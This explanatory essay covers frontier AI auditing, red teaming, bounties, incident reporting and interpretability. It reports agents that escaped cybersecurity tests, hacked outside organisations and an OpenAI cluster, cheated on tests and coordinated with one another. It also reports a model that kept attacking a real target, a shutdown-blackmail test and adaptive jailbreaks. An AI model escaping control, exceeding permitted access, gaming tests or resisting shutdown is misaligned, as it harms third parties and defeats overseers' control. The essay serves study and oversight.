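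In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. This covers more than the 2020 definition of a verifiable claim, because an auditor would also ask whether the company should do better than it claims.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), AVERI's main paper, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that people can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, the levels range from limited to very high assurance, and auditors get more access at each level. At the lowest, auditors spend limited time on particular systems, much as outside testers already do. At the highest, they check continuously and look for deliberate deception, which might give governments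 enough confidence to rely on the results in a treaty.

The levels could help competitors discount lenient audits, because when a company announces that it has passed an audit, they can ask at what level. But the levels describe how thorough the audit was, so a company could still pass a very thorough audit against a weak standard.

Brundage also told the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that auditors should examine companies as well as their models (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). Testing a finished model cannot show whether the company protects it from theft, how staff use more powerful unreleased models, or whether managers ignore warnings.

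Without a law requiring audits, AVERI needs another way to persuade companies to accept them. The Decoder mentions business customers and insurers, who could demand an audit before they buy a model or insure its developer. Their interests only partly overlap with the public's. An insurer cares about the losses it would have to cover, and those may not include most of the harm from a catastrophe.

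### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed public example of frontier auditing is METR's work on Anthropic, which began as a practice exercise. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act against people's wishes and contribute to a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, they judged this risk very low but not negligible, and they published METR's independent review alongside the report.

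Later reviews were more critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February report on whether Anthropic's models could dangerously automate AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its opinion changed after it talked to Anthropic, a stage that auditors often keep private.

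Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a chapter on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Like a safety case, the chapter breaks its conclusion into claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Another is that the company's safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. The company's reassurance therefore depends heavily on the first claim.

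In October, METR published its review of this chapter, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its argument but could not check the evidence against the company's records. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

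They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training that shapes the models' aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, their main reason for thinking the risk is low will stop holding as the models improve.

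Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports the 2020 case for privileged access, since even a careful reader of everything Anthropic published would have formed too favourable an impression.

Anthropic then opened up further. On 15 October it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space, as reported by 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The company has no veto over the publication of their risk analyses, though it can still redact confidential information. METR published two results on 5 November:

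| Assessment | What METR saw | What Anthropic redacted | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment chapter (October) | The internal report only | Nothing, although it could have vetoed the review | Risk was probably low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| Chapter on automated AI research (November) | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Non-public information, with important redactions described | Risk was low, but the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |
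| Speed of Anthropic's AI research (November) | Extensive internal data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier |

The warning threshold is the kind of claim the 2020 report called for, because an outsider can try to disprove it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A company that decides when it has crossed its own warning threshold has an obvious reason to decide late.

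According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR had the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

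The published finding may affect the race. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the company's faster pace with its chief executive's calls for restraint. Rivals learned that Anthropic was willing to expose embarrassing facts, which could raise trust, but also that it was speeding up. In Armstrong's race model, information about a competitor's strength can lead a company to cut its own safety effort.

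### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has written that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks many of them would have to step aside under the rules that apply to accountants. The 2020 report has similar ties, since Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the October review, was one of the report's OpenAI authors.

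METR's conduct partly answers this concern. It has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which a captured auditor would avoid doing, and it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But outsiders cannot know what it would have concluded without any social ties. METR's lack of power is a more serious problem. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, and they work for an agency that can punish it. METR can publish criticism, but Anthropic decides whether to act on it and whether to renew the arrangement.

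This arrangement resembles auditing by a private expert organisation, one of the four forms of auditing in the 2020 report. It may be the best companies can offer on their own, because only a government can give an auditor the power to compel them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to four layers of oversight. Each company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and an independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company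 fixes any problems.

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date.

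The companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will apply, and they have set no date for the auditors to finish. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In Clark and Hadfield's terms, the accord creates a market for private oversight without the government targets or licences that were meant to stop companies from choosing a lenient regulator.

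This is still a large change from 2020, when Brundage and his co-authors could only suggest studying how audits might work. If the auditors publish their results, outsiders can compare six companies on similar promises for the first time. The value of the audits depends largely on how much access each company grants. A company that wants to reassure its rivals has a reason to choose a demanding auditor.

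### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most developed rules on audit trails. Developers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, must design them to log events automatically while running. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and documents about the system's design, data and testing for ten years. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, for many systems until December 2027.

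The Act relies on outside certifiers for only some high-risk systems and lets developers assess many of the others themselves. The certifiers resemble Clark and Hadfield's private regulators, since governments designate them and developers choose and pay them.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to evaluate them, test them against attacks and document how they built them. The European Commission's AI Office can request the documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they comply also calls for independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions, such as for a model no riskier than one already shown to be safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

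American states require less. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required annual outside audits of developers of the largest models. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that redacts its published documents must describe and justify the redactions and keep the original text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two. But neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires a company to hire an auditor. Brundage discussed the weaknesses of both laws with Rozenshtein.

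### What OpenAI has agreed to

In 2020 OpenAI said it would look to adopt several of the ten mechanisms. It has since let outsiders examine its models many times. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, OpenAI shared some of the model's reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published, so readers could not be sure that METR had been free to report everything important.

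In early 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic, Google and Meta in a pilot assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether such agents might start operating outside the developer's control. METR reported that, apart from any redactions it noted, no company had redacted information important to its conclusions. The assessment went beyond testing finished products because it covered systems that customers might never see.

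OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord, which commits the company to hiring an outside auditor by the end of 2026. The EU code commits OpenAI to outside evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI could withdraw from the accord without breaking any law. If it left the EU code, it would still have to comply with the AI Act, and the Commission could still send in its own experts.

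## What do red teams, bounties and incident reports add?

An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but those tests may miss a danger nobody thought of. Brundage and colleagues suggested that developers could uncover such dangers by attacking their own systems, paying outsiders to attack them, and telling one another when something goes wrong.

### Attacking a system before others do

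In a red team exercise, people look for flaws in a plan, an organisation or a technical system by thinking and acting like an attacker. Computer security teams do this routinely. People who did not build a system may find it easier than its developers to imagine how to abuse it. In 2020 a growing number of AI labs had red teams, but few developers had staff who knew much about threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how.

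Besides exercises within each company, Brundage and colleagues wanted to try forming a community of professional red teamers from different organisations, focused on one well-defined kind of AI. Its members could publish advice and spot attacks that work on many companies' systems. Sharing the cost would help small developers that cannot afford a good team. However, the fiercest competitors may have both the most to gain from such a community and the most to hide. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, could learn from one another's failures, but they also want to protect their designs.

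The report warned that a shared community of red teams might come to rely on similar methods and create a false sense of security. Suppose two red teams each miss 20% of the serious flaws in a model. If their blind spots are unrelated, they will both miss only 4% of the flaws. If they use the same methods, they may both miss the same 20%, and the second team would increase confidence in the model without finding any new flaws.

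In 2022, OpenAI began asking outside experts to attack its systems before release, first with the image generator DALL-E 2. More than 50 experts examined GPT-4 before it came out in March 2023, and that September the company set up a Red Teaming Network of outside specialists. The network is the kind of community the 2020 report described, except that it serves only OpenAI, which decides what the public learns about the findings.

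A more open exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Over a few days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tried to make the models state falsehoods, show bias or reveal information that the models had instructions to keep secret. Many people without special access found flaws in less than an hour. But participants did not know whose model they were attacking, and the organisers published their analysis the following year, after newer models had come out. The results were therefore little help to a customer choosing between companies.

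Government testers now come closest to a shared red team. In 2025 Britain's AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing some products, enforcing some policies differently and retraining some of the filters that detect misuse. AISI also attacked prototypes of an Anthropic safeguard. A government tester can apply what it learns at one company when it tests a rival, without the companies exchanging secrets or worrying about competition law. However, the 2020 warning about similar methods applies more strongly as companies rely more on the same few testers.

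### How much do the tests miss?

Recent evidence suggests that routine tests can miss many weaknesses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences meant to stop people from misusing or hijacking language models. Most of the defences had let through almost no attacks in their original tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The earlier tests had largely used fixed collections of known attacks, but real attackers change their approach when one fails.

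A missed flaw can also harm the developer. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards before it released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 12 June the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards, and it barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests.

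According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the flaw was not serious, because several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities without any trick. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and there was no agreed standard for judging it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports a similar argument with a hacker who claimed to have beaten the safeguards shortly after launch. (A jailbreak is an input that gets around a model's safeguards.)

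Anthropic is therefore drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily other people could find it.

Such a scale would make red teaming more useful as evidence. An outsider learns little from hearing that a company's testers found 12 jailbreaks, because 12 trivial jailbreaks may matter less than one that works for any request. Companies would still have to let someone else check the scores, since each has a reason to rate its own flaws as minor.

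### Paying strangers to find flaws

Developers usually choose their own red teams, but outsiders find serious problems too. By 2020 researchers had uncovered racial bias in an algorithm that affected the care of millions of American patients. Customers who noticed a problem often had to complain on social media or to the press.

Software companies already had an answer for security flaws. In a "bug bounty" programme, a company pays people who report a flaw to it instead of publishing it or selling it to criminals, and it usually pays more for worse flaws. To extend this to bias and safety, Brundage and colleagues wrote, a company would have to work out several things:

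- how much to pay for problems of different kinds and severity;
- how to collect reports and judge them fairly;
- when to tell the public about a problem;
- how to fix what people find;
- how to avoid perverse incentives, such as a vague bounty that draws talented people into unimportant work.

Flaws are harder to fix in AI than in ordinary software. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but a bias may be spread throughout a neural network. Brundage and colleagues thought some companies should pay for reports of such flaws even when no fix is available, because users benefit from an accurate description of what a system gets wrong. They also noted that security researchers commonly give a company limited time to respond before going public, and that the AI field had no comparable custom.

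Twitter tried the idea in 2021. The previous year, users had complained that its photo-cropping software favoured white faces, and Twitter's own study had found some bias. The company published the code and gave people about a week to demonstrate further harms, which judges scored with a published rubric. The first prize, $3,500, went to Bogdan Kulynych, who showed that the software favoured faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it disadvantaged people with white or grey hair and favoured English text over Arabic.

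The bounty uncovered harms that Twitter's study had not covered, and it cost very little. It was an easy case, because the software did one simple thing, Twitter had already reduced its use, and anyone could run the code. A company that sells access to a large model is unlikely to publish the model for a bounty. Twitter laid off the team behind the bounty in November 2022.

### Which flaws do companies pay for?

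OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023, three years after its own staff had helped recommend bounties for bias and safety. The programme paid between $200 and $20,000 for ordinary security flaws and excluded problems with the models' behaviour. OpenAI explained that safety problems in a model are not individual bugs it can fix directly. Brundage and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty but did not think it was a reason to refuse payment.

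Later programmes do cover safety, but most concentrate on a few severe dangers.

| Programme | Who could take part | What the top reward was for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Selected researchers | A "universal" jailbreak, which works on a wide range of dangerous requests | $15,000 |
| Anthropic public demonstration, February 2025 | Anyone | A universal jailbreak for eight questions about chemical weapons | $20,000 |
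| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | Approved applicants | A universal jailbreak for ten questions about biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Anyone | Harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of company secrets and similar problems | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | Approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | A universal jailbreak for a set of biology questions | $50,000 |

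None of these programmes focuses on bias, which the 2020 report had listed alongside safety. Companies may find it easier to write rules for jailbreaks than for bias, since judges need only check whether the model answered a fixed list of questions. Deciding whether a model is unfair, and to whom, takes more judgement.

### What Anthropic's prizes revealed

The most informative results come from Anthropic, which used bounties to test filters that block requests and answers about weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking an early version. They had to make the model answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, and nobody succeeded.

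Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. By its count, 339 serious participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 conversations with the model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

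The two results are consistent. If attackers find a universal jailbreak about once in 3,700 hours on average, there is a 44% chance that they will find none in 3,000 hours, so the clean result from the private bounty could easily have been luck. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different questions, and the demonstration's automatic grader told people immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its filters unchanged all week, but it can update them when it notices a real attack.

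The flaws people found helped improve the system. Anthropic later reported that more testing had exposed two broad types of attack that still worked, and it built a new version to address them. In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness in the new version and no universal jailbreak. That is a strong result against a single attacker, but a hundred equally skilled people would put in 1,700 hours in about two working days, so a company has to keep watching for attacks after release.

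### What a quiet bounty means

OpenAI (2026) opened its safety bounty to the public on 25 March. It mainly covers problems with agents, such as an attacker tricking a user's agent into leaking private information, and excludes general jailbreaks. Quinn, a technology reporter, notes that the highest reward is $7,500, while OpenAI pays up to $100,000 for a conventional security flaw.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an outside critique, reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six findings since July 2025, when the critique says the programme began, and that the average recent payment was $250. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust. But few researchers may know about the programme, or OpenAI, which does not publish its decisions, may be rejecting valid reports. A bounty with few winners is therefore good evidence of safety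 only if outsiders know how many people tried and what the company turned down.

The rules also exclude some dangerous attacks. An attack that hijacks a user's agent must work at least half the time to qualify. One that works 10% of the time would earn nothing, yet a criminal who tried it on 20 people would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI may have set the threshold to avoid getting many reports about chance errors. It could accept a lower success rate for more harmful attacks.

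OpenAI discloses less about its biology bounty. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent and private. If nobody can win a large prize, that is some evidence that the safeguard works, and the evidence gets stronger as the prize grows. But participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public will usually have to rely on OpenAI to say whether anyone has won. Keeping the jailbreaks secret is sensible because they could help someone make a weapon, but OpenAI could still publish how many people took part, how many hours they spent and how many succeeded, as Anthropic did.

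If anyone can download a model, a bounty for finding its flaws protects the public best before release. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool that OpenAI offered in August 2025 for new flaws in two such models. OpenAI could learn from the results, but it could not repair the copies that people had already downloaded.

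### Why companies keep quiet about failures

In the 2020 report, an AI incident is undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm. Companies prefer to publicise their successes, which gives regulators and customers too favourable a picture. If companies shared their incidents, others could fix the same problems in their own systems, and outsiders would know what to ask about.

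Incident sharing poses a collective action problem. Suppose there are four companies, and each report loses the company that makes it 2 points and gains each of the other three 1 point. If all four report, each gains 3 and loses 2, so all are better off than if nobody reports. But a company that stays silent while the others report gains 3 and loses nothing. Each company does better by staying silent whatever the others do, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it.

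Brundage and colleagues proposed that a neutral third party handle anonymous reports. It would sign a non-disclosure agreement with each company, collect the company's private reports and remove any identifying details. A secure online database would hold the anonymized reports, and researchers would look for patterns in them. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since 1976. Pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which is not the regulator, and NASA removes the names before publishing the reports.

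In the example, if anonymity cuts the cost of a report from 2 to 0.5, a company still does slightly better by staying silent. But if outsiders discover one in four hidden incidents, the fine needed to make reporting worthwhile must exceed 8 without anonymity and only 2 with it. Anonymity and a legal duty to report therefore work well together.

Incident reports may be difficult to keep anonymous in frontier AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies build the most capable models, so a detailed account of an unusual incident could easily reveal which company was responsible. Removing the details would protect the company but make the report less useful.

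### The AI Incident Database

When the 2020 report came out, Partnership on AI was already working on incident sharing. Volunteers and contractors had built a pilot database by collecting public reports of harm. The AI Incident Database opened to the public later that year, and a separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. By the end of 2025 the database listed well over 1,000 incidents. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 new ones in 2024, 56% more than the year before.

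These figures do not show how quickly AI is becoming more dangerous. More people use AI each year, and the database depends largely on news reports, so it grows when journalists pay more attention. The database gives researchers and companies a useful record of past failures, but it does not solve the problem that most concerned Brundage and colleagues, because incidents that a company does not report never reach the press.

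### What must companies report by law?

The 2020 report suggested that experience with voluntary sharing could eventually inform laws. The European Union and California now have laws on incident reporting. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Once the delayed rules for high-risk systems apply, makers of those systems will have a similar duty to report, normally within 15 days.

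California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If death or serious injury is an imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. A public office will then do part of the job that Brundage and colleagues had in mind for a neutral third party.

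California's definition is narrow. It covers a loss of control or theft of model weights only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers catastrophes themselves, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count. Many near misses therefore fall outside the law, although they are often the most useful incidents to share because companies can learn from them before anyone gets hurt.

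### The agents that left their tests

The most serious trial of incident sharing so far came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
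| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff responded to a failure that the agents had caused, then allowed the tests to resume |
| 8–13 July | Agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI said its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic began searching its own records |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed three incidents |
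| 26 August | OpenAI published its full technical report, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July failure did not know what one team had seen in late May or understand its significance. They fixed the immediate weaknesses and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had found new weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues had noted that employees can spot unsafe practices only if they are well informed about their company's work. An industry-wide database would not have helped, because nobody had yet recognised the May sighting as an incident worth reporting.

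OpenAI found that its agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers. They rarely gave up, even on problems that may have had no solution. Agents that were supposed to work separately also left messages for one another, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals. These findings could help any company that trains agents in a similar way, and no outsider could have worked them out from the attack alone.

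OpenAI took weeks to give a full account. It published its first post quickly, the day after it linked its agents to the attack (OpenAI, 2026), but Hugging Face had already gone public, so silence would have been risky. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies soon demanded more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a press event. A few days later, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's full report came 36 days after the first post and revealed, among other things, that the agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

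Anthropic's response is the best evidence that sharing works. It began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents within another day, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations it had been able to reach had not noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have stayed hidden much longer. Anthropic also had more choice than OpenAI about whether to disclose, since none of the victims had complained. A company that cared only about its short-term reputation might have told only the victims.

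Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, the connection was open. The three models responded differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after its written reasoning noted that the target was real, and it reached several hundred rows of a company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, wrongly concluded that it was not, and released harmful code that ran on 15 real systems.
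- A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real.

This pattern could mean that newer models behave better, but three isolated cases are not enough to establish that. Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 case and found that two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at "concerning rates". The newer models took those actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This was true in the re-run, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real system.

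Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's aims, and listed how they differed from OpenAI's. This may be fair, since OpenAI's agents broke out through an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's used a connection that someone had left open. But a company that reports on itself chooses how to describe its failures, and its first account can be incomplete. Anthropic's later searches found a fourth incident. Brundage and colleagues had warned that incident reports show that a company acknowledges some failures, and that it needs other mechanisms to show that it has reported them all. Anthropic said it was arranging for METR to review all the transcripts.

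### How regulators responded

The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* noted that the cases raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. It is unclear whether California's law required either company to report them. Nobody was physically hurt, so the incidents would count as critical safety incidents under that law only if the models had deceived their developers in the way it describes. OpenAI's agents did get around its controls in an event the company called "unprecedented", but it is debatable whether they used deception and whether the tests were designed to bring out such behaviour.

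The European Commission reacted faster. By 1 August it was discussing the incidents with both companies, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The next day it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In October it sent both companies formal requests for information about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of those powers.

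The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales if it finds that the company broke the rules. The Commission itself says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies were running internal tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but neither company meant to test its models in them. Some of the models involved, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, were more than research prototypes. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as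 a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

If the Commission fines a company that came forward as heavily as one that hid the same failure, the next company to find an incident will have a reason to keep quiet, especially if its victims have not noticed. Competition authorities deal with a similar problem by reducing or waiving fines for the first member of a cartel to confess. If the exemption covers these tests, companies will have no duty under the Act to report what happens in them, even though some of the most capable models run there with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use.

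## What can interpretability, privacy tools and secure chips show?

Auditors, bounty hunters and incident databases depend on what people notice and choose to report. Brundage and colleagues hoped that software and hardware could supply some evidence more directly. The tool a developer needs depends on the claim. If a bank says its model refused a loan because of the applicant's debts, someone has to look inside the model to check. A translation service that promises not to read its users' documents needs a way to process text it cannot see. A company that says it is running the model an auditor tested needs a way to prove what its servers are running.

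### Explaining what a model does

Interpretability is the study of how and why a model produces its outputs. Brundage and colleagues found it hard to define more precisely, because a good explanation depends on who wants it. An applicant wants to know why they were refused, while a regulator wants to know how the model treats everyone. In 2020 New York was investigating apparent gender discrimination in the Apple Card's credit limits, the sort of case where both would want answers. Brundage and colleagues expected auditors in other sensitive fields to ask for explanations, as they already did in finance. They also accepted that a system with a long, good record might not need to be explained.

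An explanation of a model must tell its reader enough to judge how the model reaches its answers, and it must be faithful, meaning it reflects what the model does. Suppose a model labels photographs of wolves correctly, but only because most of them have snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow is faithful and useful, since the reader can predict that the model will mislabel other animals in the snow. One that highlights the ears and muzzle would look more sensible but be wrong. Brundage and colleagues warned that explanations like the second create "unjustified trust". Researchers can test usefulness by surveying readers. Faithfulness is harder to test because there is nothing to compare the explanation with, and anyone who already knew how the model would behave would not need the explanation.

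Explanations of today's language models have the same problem. Researchers often break a model's internal activity into "features", patterns that become active when the text concerns a particular subject. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model the colour of grass, and two features became active that both seemed to stand for green. Suppressing one made the model answer "red", but suppressing the other left the answer as "green". The second feature turned out to concern the numerical codes that programmers use for colours, and suppressing it made the model give the code for blue when asked for the code for green.

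The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the only feature in each group that affected the answer. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing scores 0.5 on average. Given sample texts that activate each feature, the standard way to describe one, Claude scored 0.457, little better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature makes more likely improved the score only to 0.446. Adding the later features that each one feeds into improved it to 0.355. The researchers call this work preliminary, and they chose groups that were hard to tell apart.

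Such mistakes could matter for safety. In one fictional test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the test and refuses. The researchers found several features that seemed to represent desperation, but only one made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened, while the others seemed to concern talking about desperation. A company that monitored one of the others could truthfully claim to be watching for desperation and still miss the behaviour it was worried about.

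### From full explanations to warning signs

For years the most ambitious interpretability researchers wanted to work out a network's whole mechanism. In late 2025 Nanda, Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from this goal to problems whose solutions they could test. Anthropic's team has made a similar move and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

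Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but they are losing this source of evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers will have to monitor their internal activity instead. Anthropic already runs monitors that use tools to translate this activity into text, though Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

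One such tool, the Jacobian lens, lists concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. It estimates how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect the output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts positions into groups, mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. This version finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but the need for filtering shows that a readable list of concepts can easily include some that play no part in the answer.

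According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or working with the interpretability start-up Goodfire. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main function, whereas the standard view is that they mix unrelated concepts. If he is right, full explanations may be easier to reach than the two large teams now assume.

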